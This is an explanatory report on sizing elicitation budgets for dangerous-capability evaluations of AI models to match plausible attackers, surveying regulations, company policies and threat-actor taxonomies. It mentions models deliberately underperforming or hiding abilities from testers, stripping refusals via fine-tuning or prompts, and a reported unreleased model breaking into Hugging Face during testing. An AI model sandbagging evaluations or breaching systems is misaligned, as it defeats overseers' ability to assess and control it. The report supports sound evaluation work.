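# Matching elicitation budgets to the resources of plausible adversaries in AI capability evaluations

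## What is an elicitation budget, and why would an attacker's resources set it?

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers and government institutes test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Many developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Testers often hope for a rule-out, the conclusion that a model falls short of a threshold. How far a rule-out can be trusted depends on how hard testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, because a plain request rarely reveals everything a language model can do. Elicitation is the work testers do after training to get a model to perform as well as it can, including better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task). An elicitation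 budget is the money, compute, staff time, expertise, data and calendar time that testers devote to this work in an evaluation.

Evaluators have no agreed way to set that budget. Under the matching rule, the resources used for elicitation should equal those the relevant threat actor could use. A threat actor (also "attacker" or "adversary") is any person, group or state that might misuse the model. Under the proportional rule, the elicitation budget should be a set share of the developer's spending on training, or on post-training, which covers all training after the first large run on general data. Either rule can include a safety margin, a gap between the measured result and the threshold to allow for what testing may have missed.

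A small elicitation budget can raise a model's score substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a coding model that anyone can download, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Each puzzle hides a string of text that the solver has to find. The model ran in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and could use up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt. It solved an average of 58% of the puzzles on first attempts. The team then raised performance to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, using eight GPU-hours of computing that cost less than $36, with no stronger model or outside expertise.

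Part of the gain comes from a change in what counts as success. The 58% is a first-try rate, whereas the largest improvements came when the model could try again. The usual measure for that is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. A model that solves a task in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@5 of about 84%.

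Whether the second figure is the fair one depends on the attacker's situation. Someone taking apart a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like and usually knows at once when an attempt has worked, while someone attacking a login page that locks after a few failures may get only one try. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for the two cases.

The 58% was therefore a lower bound. A model that fails a task may succeed with more help, whereas a success shows that the model can do the task, unless it had memorised the answer or found a loophole in the test. Under-elicitation means reporting a lower capability than users or attackers could reach because too little effort went into the test. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats its measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete as lower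 bounds for this reason. The underestimate can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, cites research that puts the gains from elicitation on a par with five to twenty times more training compute.

### What goes into a budget

Test-time compute is the easiest part to count. Evaluators usually cap it with a token budget, a limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised that limit for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that the same resource buys very different amounts on different tests:

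| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough estimates. They varied between models by nearly as much as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. SWE-Bench Pro already runs on a generous budget, which may explain its flat result, but HealthBench does not, and more tokens did almost nothing there either. Letting the model submit another answer did help on HealthBench, adding about 14 points on a pass/fail version of the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was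 told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not. In much of cybersecurity, an attacker gets that feedback from the attempt itself, since a break-in either works or fails.

More spending also seems to keep improving results in cybersecurity, at least on offensive tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares security agents by cost, success on offensive puzzles rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. An evaluator who stops early will therefore tend to underestimate offensive capability more than defensive capability.

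Fine-tuning compute is a separate item in the budget because an attacker pays for it before the attack starts. Wei and colleagues ran their model on 54 other puzzles for practice and fine-tuned it on the 33 successful runs. The fine-tuned model did better than the original on the unseen puzzles at every number of attempts they tried. Doubling the length of training raised first-try success on the practice puzzles but made the model's answers less varied, so retries helped less. On a budget as small as $36, though, training was poor value. The best use of the money was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which takes one extra call to the model per retry.

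Training of this kind needs data, which takes work to obtain. An attacker must build a practice copy of the target, and an evaluator must set tasks aside. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, which is to tune prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the test items and report results only on the 20 to 30% that nobody looked at while tuning. Without that separation, extra effort can inflate the score, because the testers have fitted their methods to the questions they report on.

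The remaining items in the budget are people and time. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its work on task length, and a token count would not include that labor. Domain expertise is a separate need from engineering skill. AISI notes that writing effective prompts and judging the answers both require knowledge of the field, so a team without a virologist may fail to recognize a good answer or a bad one. Calendar time is the hardest to get, because a team testing before a launch has a deadline, while an attacker who holds a copy of the model can wait for better methods and then apply them.

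### What access allows

An attacker's access limits how they can use their resources. Someone who reaches a model through a chat window or a programming interface can write prompts, build a scaffold and retry, but the developer can monitor use, update filters and close accounts. Someone who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can use the same methods and also train the model further, out of the developer's sight. Outsiders get weights through theft or publication. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives this as the main reason to think about attackers before release.

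Evaluators are also limited by their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. Black-box access means sending queries and reading answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it on the tester's own data, which gives a more reliable upper estimate of capability. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. A tester with only black-box access cannot reproduce what a thief with the weights would do, no matter how much the tester spends.

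Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and in a table of scores a refusal looks the same as an inability to do the task. An attacker who has the model's weights can train the refusals away, and one who doesn't may find a prompt that gets past them. Evaluators therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. NAAIMES asks testers to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

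A helpful-only model is convenient because one version can be used for many different tests, but it does not remove every cause of underperformance. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that a model may imitate the level of a human writer instead of working out the best answer, or may deliberately hold back on a few tasks that matter to it. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself can remove more of these causes, provided the training examples resemble the test and the graders can recognise a good answer, but it requires a new training set for each capability.

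### Why name an attacker?

AISI says it aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't establish when to stop. Evaluators can always try another prompt, another tool or another million tokens, and no number of failures proves that the next attempt would fail. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the cap. NAAIMES defines elicitation more cautiously, as something that need not aim at the upper bound, only at a level relevant to what the evaluation is meant to measure.

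One such level is what plausible improvement after training could reach. To estimate it, the evaluator starts with basic elicitation and then sorts the remaining failures. Some have little to do with ability, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses or gives up with most of its tokens unused. The evaluator fixes these or counts the task as solved. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator makes a good-faith attempt to overcome these on practice tasks and accepts any that remain. Some failures fall in between because fixing them for one kind of task would hurt performance on another, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator can stop when they know of no easy change that would raise the score by much. This stopping point is usable, although it depends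 on the evaluator's judgement of what is easy and what is plausible.

That judgement has to vary with the user because, as AISI points out, malicious actors differ in their elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and access to compute. Fine-tuning on a rented cluster is routine for some groups and impossible for others.

Once an evaluator names the attacker, they can compare the test team's resources with the attacker's instead of running an open-ended search. According to Redwood Research, if a red team (a group of testers who play the attacker) has more labour and skill than the real attackers, its results bound what those attackers could achieve. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, because it is probably larger than all of them combined and more skilled. If someone publishes a better fine-tuning method, the red team can repeat the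 test with it. The argument is weaker when the weights are public, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model after a bad result. It also fails for very broad adversaries, since no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the resulting claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This one argues from inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place. It begins with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target, for instance a technical non-expert who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The danger comes from uplift, the amount a model adds to what an actor could already do without it. The claim to test is therefore that the model does not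 raise the non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Testers use tasks that stand in for the real attack, and the scores either support or defeat the claim. A critic can challenge any step, including the assumption that the testers tried as hard as the non-expert would.

An evaluation is much harder to criticize when the evaluator hasn't named an attacker. Zhang observes that developers say they want realistic tests, but that realism always depends on who the attacker is, and can't be a "checkable criterion" if nobody specifies one. Even the choice between reporting pass@5 and pass@100 has no right answer until the evaluator has said how much time and money the attacker has. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now includes a version of the matching rule, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' policies on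 whether their elicitation keeps up with that of potential attackers.

The description of the actor can be short. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, assumes an adversary with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field, repeated access to a commercial interface and no laboratory. That is enough to exclude fine-tuning from the budget and include long conversations. It also limits any reassuring result to the claim that an actor with these resources could not get this outcome from this model. Anyone who got the outcome with those resources would refute the claim, but someone who used the model's weights and a cluster of chips would not.

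## What do regulations and company policies ask evaluators to match?

The EU's version of the matching rule is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. The chapter is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

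Appendix 3.2 sets minimum standards for elicitation in a full risk assessment, which a company must carry out at least before it puts a model on the market. Lighter checks during development are exempt. A company that has signed must use techniques that are at least state of the art, to avoid under-elicitation and to guard against a model that hides its abilities from testers. It must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario, and match the way people will use the model, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. To work out what that use will be, it looks at the products it plans to build and any it knows of that run on similar models.

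The appendix doesn't list misuse actors or say what they can spend. The company develops its own risk scenarios, and these determine which actors are relevant. A company that considers only weak attackers therefore only has to match limited resources.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers the evaluation team's resources. Team members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a relevant PhD, having developed a recognized evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The company must provide enough staff, enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the scores. The team should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and sometimes access to its internal workings. Outside evaluators should receive the same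 kinds of support.

The Code asks only that most resources be "adequate". It gives a figure only for time, citing at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

### Where the EU duties pull apart

Each of these duties is a minimum, so in practice the company has to do as much work as the most demanding one requires, and which duty is most demanding depends on the attacker.

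Suppose a company's scenario involves a novice with a chatbot subscription. To match the novice, testers would use patient prompting and some retries. State-of-the-art elicitation would also include fine-tuning and custom scaffolds, which the novice could not manage. If the model failed even then, the result would be reassuring, but if it succeeded, the company would need a second test with weaker elicitation to find out whether the novice could get the same result.

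For a state program the problem is reversed. Testers could apply every technique they know for 20 business days and still fall well short of a government that had stolen the weights and could spend a year on them. They would have met the state-of-the-art duty but not the matching duty. The 20-day example doesn't help, because it depends on the type of risk and the evaluation method, not on how long the attacker could keep working.

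The duty to match expected use concerns ordinary customers, who may be better or worse equipped than an attacker. A company that sells a coding assistant has to test the model with the assistant's scaffold, and this also helps in assessing misuse, because anyone who buys the product gets the scaffold. But testing a plain chat product is a poor guide to what someone could do with downloaded weights and their own tools.

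The Code's introductory recitals allow a company to use a method simpler than the state of the art if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exemption works when the evidence does not come from a capability test, or when the model is obviously too weak to pose the risk. In closer cases it is nearly circular, because nobody can tell whether a simple test was conclusive without knowing what a more thorough test would have shown.

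### The American draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, advises developers to get the best performance they can through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or other means. If a threat actor could still apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, it says developers should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results".

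The draft gives more detailed guidance on red teams that try to get around a model's safeguards. It recommends that developers compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the team has less, developers can compensate by making its job easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. If an attacker could spend six months and the team can't, the evaluator could start the team partway through the attack.

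The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects such gaps because an organization may be unable to reproduce an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and because a realistic imitation may itself be dangerous or unethical, as when it would mean making a volatile substance. The institute also notes that one capability may call for several threat profiles. A criminal organization and a nation state might use automated vulnerability discovery in different ways, so evaluators may have to compare a single test result with two different sets of resources.

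This is easier to comply with than the EU rule, but also easier to comply with superficially. The draft gives no method for estimating how much a resource gap would change a score, so a developer could "account for" a large gap with a sentence of caution. Its documentation requirements are also uneven. For red-teaming, developers should record the team's resources, access and time. For capability tests, they should record their methods, results and limitations, but the list doesn't mention a comparison with the attacker.

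The guidelines are voluntary, and the institute issued the January 2025 text as a draft for a second round of public comment. The institute wrote it partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked that month.

### What companies promise

Several developers' own policies address attackers' resources. Zhang, who surveyed twelve developers' policies as of April 21, 2026, quotes Microsoft's February 2025 policy that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". Microsoft would have to spend about $1 million to match an attacker with that budget, but to extrapolate, it could run tests at several smaller budgets and project the trend. This is much cheaper but depends on the trend continuing.

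Meta's policy, which it rewrote in April 2026, comes closest to an itemized budget. According to Zhang, Meta aims to model competent and motivated adversaries whose abilities match how it is releasing the model. It counts monetary costs and access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories, but the passage gives no amounts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract from the AI model. Testers use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI says this approximates "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and adjusts it to the access it expects them to have. For example, it fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights, but this example does not cover theft of the weights.

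Using the best available scaffolds sets a standard for technique that probably exceeds what OpenAI's "novice" actor, someone with a basic relevant technical background, would manage. This standard doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how much compute to use or how long to continue, and a patient attacker could exceed the testers on all three. OpenAI partly acknowledges this by treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It also commits to reassessing its evaluations as techniques improve.

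OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its public summary for the EU Code and its official framework under California's law on frontier AI. It repeats that one-time elicitation gives a lower bound, and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It does not repeat the aim of approximating what threat actors could do.

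The omission doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's testing has changed, since OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices. It could still matter in California, where a developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* may be harder to enforce than one in the document that OpenAI has designated as its framework under California law.

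In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two thresholds, for cyber capability, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The report doesn't attribute this underestimate to weak elicitation.

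In *Path to Astra* (September 1), OpenAI still applied the existing framework and designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify new training practices. The wording on elicitation matters less for Astra's cyber capabilities now that the model has crossed the threshold, but it still matters wherever OpenAI wants to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

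Anthropic also rewrote its policy, and version 3.1 dates from April 2026. The passage on realism that Zhang quotes from it concerns which actors the company should consider when it argues about the risk from its systems, not how much effort testers should make. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind considers the "low to medium resourced actors" who would gain most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt to steal a model. If that is right, a budget matched to these actors can leave out fine-tuning stolen weights. It would have to include fine-tuning if DeepMind sold that as a service or published the weights.

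### How policies describe the attacker

Zhang collected every passage in the twelve policies that describes a threat actor for these weapons or for cyberattacks. Most describe the actor's skill or education. Some are just labels, such as "well-resourced", and Zhang points out that the policies often don't define them or the boundary between low and medium skill.

Magic, a small AI developer, is the exception. Its July 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends "3 months and $1m in compute" and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An outsider could use those figures to check whether a test was large enough. The $1m is almost 28,000 times the $36 of compute that Wei and colleagues used to improve their hacking agent, and the Code's 20 business days are roughly a third of the three months.

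Even Magic's description covers money for compute but not for data or hired experts, and the quoted passage doesn't specify whether the student has the model's weights. Meta's cyber threshold refers to work that would take teams of human experts a month or more, but that figure describes how hard the task is without AI, not what an attacker with the model could spend.

Zhang also points out that the developers that describe attackers in the most detail mainly sell access to closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax publish their weights, so they can't withdraw a model after a mistake, yet they have largely not disclosed which attackers they have in mind.

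### How the policies scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, graded twelve companies on whether they justify their elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match potential threat actors. This was one of 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The table shows those grades next to the descriptions Zhang found a few months later. Anthropic and Meta replaced their policies in between, so their grades refer to older versions.

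| Company | Attackers named for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Attackers named for cyberattacks | Grade for matching attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novice with a basic technical background; expert; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers | 90% |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree; moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None | 75% |
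| Microsoft | Medium-skilled actor; expert with a PhD | From low-skilled to "well-resourced and expert" | 75% |
| G42 | Person with introductory biology | "A determined actor" | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors | 50% |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, high-skilled group | None, but a comparison with human expert teams | 50% |
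| Amazon | Non-expert | Moderately skilled actor, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | 25% |
| Magic | Non-expert or expert | Talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million in compute | 0% |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | None | None | 0% |

OpenAI ranked first because it described several elicitation strategies "with nuance and expertise". Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but lost marks for giving no quantities. The five lowest-ranked companies showed no awareness that their elicitation should match threat actors.

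Magic's zero is consistent with its description of the attacker because the figures in that description define a dangerous capability and don't commit its testers to using three months or $1 million. OpenAI does commit its testers to matching the attacker, but it gives no figures. An outsider would need both the commitment and the figures to check whether a company had matched its attacker.

The median grade on this criterion was about 38%, well above the median of 18% for the frameworks as a whole. Companies did worse on the related question of how they allow for later improvements in fine-tuning, scaffolds and other methods. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest with 50%, Microsoft partly because it had promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. A company could therefore match an attacker on the day of the test but have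 no stated plan for the better methods the attacker might use a year later.

SaferAI's researchers graded only what companies had written. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the documents may not reflect actual practice. Matching attackers accounts for only 1.5% of a company's total grade under the study's weights. Broader comparisons have less room for such detail. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses 33 indicators across six areas of company practice, and safety frameworks are only part of that.

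The natural place to state an assumed budget would be the system card or model card, the report a developer publishes with its model. Zhang finds that evaluations generally rely on assumptions about threat actors without stating them. In one of his examples, from February 2026, Anthropic does name the attacker, acknowledging that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. But as with the labels in the policies, a reader can't tell from this phrase how much money, time or expertise such a program would have, or how close the testers came to matching it.

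## How does a description of an attacker become a budget?

To turn a phrase such as "moderately-resourced state programs" into a budget, an evaluator first chooses a harm scenario, names the actor in it and decides how that actor would get access to the model. The evaluator then estimates the actor's money, skill, staff and time, decides what share of these would go into using the model, and converts that share into attempts, tokens, fine-tuning and expert hours. Published guidance is fairly detailed on the early steps but much less so on the last two.

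### Choosing the harm and the actor

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts with the decision that a test has to inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so testers can skip nuclear scenarios if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants. The official is also worried only about insiders, meaning developers who work at the facilities. They already know the place, so testers can ignore outside reconnaissance and concentrate on lateral movement, which is getting from one machine to others on the same network. The last step is to set a threshold, such as the system's code spreading through the network and doing damage 10% of the time.

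These choices affect the budget. An insider needs little or no budget for breaking in. A 10% threshold implies a minimum number of attempts, because a model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time would fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and thirty in a row about 4% of the time. Gekker and colleagues do not make this calculation. They mention time limits and caps on attempts as optional ways to imitate the constraints on real attackers, but leave the number of runs and the limits on messages and tool use to the wider risk assessment.

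*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines a cyber scenario by its actor, target and method of attack. The researchers chose nine of the many possible combinations, ranging from phishing by a hobbyist to espionage by a leading state. They favored attacks with a long record and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. In two pairs of scenarios, the same attacker targets a smaller and a larger victim, so the researchers can ask whether AI brings better-defended targets within reach. They also estimate how many attacks each actor attempts in a year, which an evaluator needs to know because a gang that attacks fifty companies a year has to divide its money among them.

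### RAND's five levels

Murray and colleagues describe their actors with five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, created the levels for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how to stop attackers from stealing a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions in full:

| Level | Kind of operation | Staff | Time | Budget (up to) | Existing infrastructure |
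|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state resources |
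| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades |

Each OC level describes an operation, so one attacker can run operations at several levels. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a few priorities. An evaluator who names "a state" as the attacker still has to decide how much that state wants the result, and this decision can raise the budget ceiling from $10 million to $1 billion. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

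The levels are a poor fit for elicitation in other ways. RAND focuses on how attackers steal a model, and says little about what they do with it afterwards except that abuse is "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights, the computing power to run them and the model's architecture. The professions it lists for an OC4 team are cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations. That team could probably get into a data center, but it might have nobody who can fine-tune a language model or tell whether an answer about virology is right. An attacker who has to steal the weights first may also have spent most of the budget in the table before elicitation begins.

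RAND acknowledges that its single scale combines several things that vary separately. This is most obvious at OC3, which includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee may have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. The definitions also don't specify whether the budget has to cover wages. If it does, OC4 allows $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would leave little for chips.

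The levels are more useful for deciding what access an attacker has. RAND pairs each one with a security level, a set of defenses that should be enough to stop operations of that capacity. If a developer's defenses hold up to OC3, its evaluators can reasonably assume that a criminal group has to use the model through an ordinary account and leave the fine-tuning of stolen weights out of that group's budget, but they can't assume this for an OC4 operation. Murray and colleagues skip this step by assuming that every attacker has full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. That is close to the truth for an open-weight model, but for a closed one it is cautious and overstates how well equipped most hobbyists are.

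### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang draws on RAND's work but splits its single scale into six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each has four or five tiers, and an evaluator describes an attacker by picking one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. Single tiers alone can be combined in 12,500 ways, far more than anyone could test, but evaluators can use the scheme to describe an attacker who is rich but unskilled, or poor but patient, which they can't do with RAND's scale.

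Technical sophistication has the most direct effect on elicitation. A "basic" actor writes prompts in someone else's interface, an "intermediate" one runs a model on hardware they control, and an "advanced" one builds tools and automated workflows around the model. Changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning, begin at the "expert" level, and a "pioneer" invents new methods. An evaluator can use these levels to decide which techniques belong in the budget, then estimate how much of each the attacker could use.

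For money, Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers have actually spent and then checked the boundaries against current prices, with everything in 2026 dollars:

| Money available | Incidents used as anchors | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of British MP Stephen Timms, 2010 (about $75 at most) | Consumer access to a frontier model |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted bombing of German trains, 2006; the "underwear bomber", 2009 | Basic malware, shared laboratory space, substantial paid use of a model |
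| $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A cluster of chips for fine-tuning open-weight models |
| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning |
| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program (about $69 million) | Training a frontier model from scratch |

The evidence is better for the lower tiers. Zhang's main source is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang has much less evidence for the top tier and calls it a preliminary attempt. It is meant to cover states and groups with nearly as many resources, but its main reference case, Aum Shinrikyo, was a religious cult. It also has no upper limit, so an operation costing $11 million and one costing $1 billion get the same label.

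RAND's interviews help explain why better data on states is hard to find. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Experts also agreed less about the capabilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers than about those of weaker ones. The U.S. Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly invests $400 million to $800 million. But national totals like these don't show how much a state would spend on one operation, let alone on using an AI model in it.

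The time tiers are under a day, a day to a week, a week to a month, one to six months, and more than six months. For physical attacks, Zhang uses 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. About 5% took less than a day to plan, a quarter took 20 days or less, and another quarter took more than 285 days. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's data on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before somebody notices. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less.

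These figures measure different things, as Zhang acknowledges. The terrorism data covers preparation, and the Mandiant data covers the period after the break-in. Dwell time also ends when the defender notices, so it depends on the defender's alertness as well as the attacker's patience. Preparation time matters more for elicitation, because that is when an attacker would build a scaffold, practice on a copy of the target or fine-tune a model. An attacker with a short dwell time may still have spent months on such work, so a cyber budget based on the Mandiant figures alone could be much too small.

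The scheme has two further difficulties. First, it has no attribute for access to the model, presumably because Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose weights everyone has. Evaluators of closed models have to add one. Second, the tiers leave room for disagreement, even in Zhang's own examples. One is a radicalized graduate student in microbiology who has barely used AI beyond consumer chat products. This person is "basic" by the definitions, but Zhang puts them at "intermediate", the level of someone who runs their own models. Two evaluators who read the same description could easily differ by a tier, and between "advanced" and "expert" that would decide whether the test includes fine-tuning.

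### Fixing the elicitation in advance

Zhang proposes that evaluators tie their elicitation to the attacker's tier and register the plan before they start testing. A test for a basic actor might use only prompts designed to get past refusals. A test for an expert actor could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimization and scaffolds. The attacker's other attributes also affect the test. If the attacker already knows part of the job, testers can give the model those steps, so that it doesn't fail at something the attacker wouldn't ask it to do. If the attacker is an organization, several testers can divide the work over many sessions. Testers should also get some time to learn the environment before the timed test begins, because an attacker with months to spare would have that time.

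Zhang's proposal is modeled on the pre-analysis plan, in which medical and economic researchers commit to a method before they see their data. In their safety policies, developers would describe the attackers they have in mind, and in each model card they would report how the tests dealt with all six attributes. An outside auditor would check both documents, and a public registry would record the attacker descriptions with a date. This record would make it harder for a developer to claim, after an alarming result, that it had a weaker attacker in mind.

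The proposal would not settle the size of the budget, because Zhang attaches no amount of elicitation to any tier. Zhang's only advice about money is that tests run on relatively trivial sums may underestimate what well-funded attackers can do. Two developers could both register an advanced actor with $50,000 to $1 million, and one could spend twenty times as much as the other without either breaking the plan. A registered protocol would also have to state how the attacker's resources are converted into an elicitation budget, including the share of the attacker's money spent on the model and the prices the evaluator used.

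### A criminal group with $200,000

Zhang's second example, a gang of five that wants money quickly, shows how the conversion works. The members can build workflows around a model, know the basic concepts of hacking but little about their target, and have a week or less. Zhang places them in the $50,000 to $1 million tier. For illustration, suppose the gang has $200,000 and exactly one week, spends 10% of the money on using a model, and reaches the model through a paid account.

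That leaves $20,000 for the model. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, so the gang can afford 2,000 runs. If every run cost $60, just above the most expensive one AISI saw, the gang could afford 333.

How much 2,000 runs help the gang depends on whether the target allows retries. If it does, the gang can use every run as an attempt. If each run independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the gang would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, but an evaluator who made ten attempts at the same task would see no successes 99% of the time. If the gang gets only one try, it can use the rest of the money only for practice.

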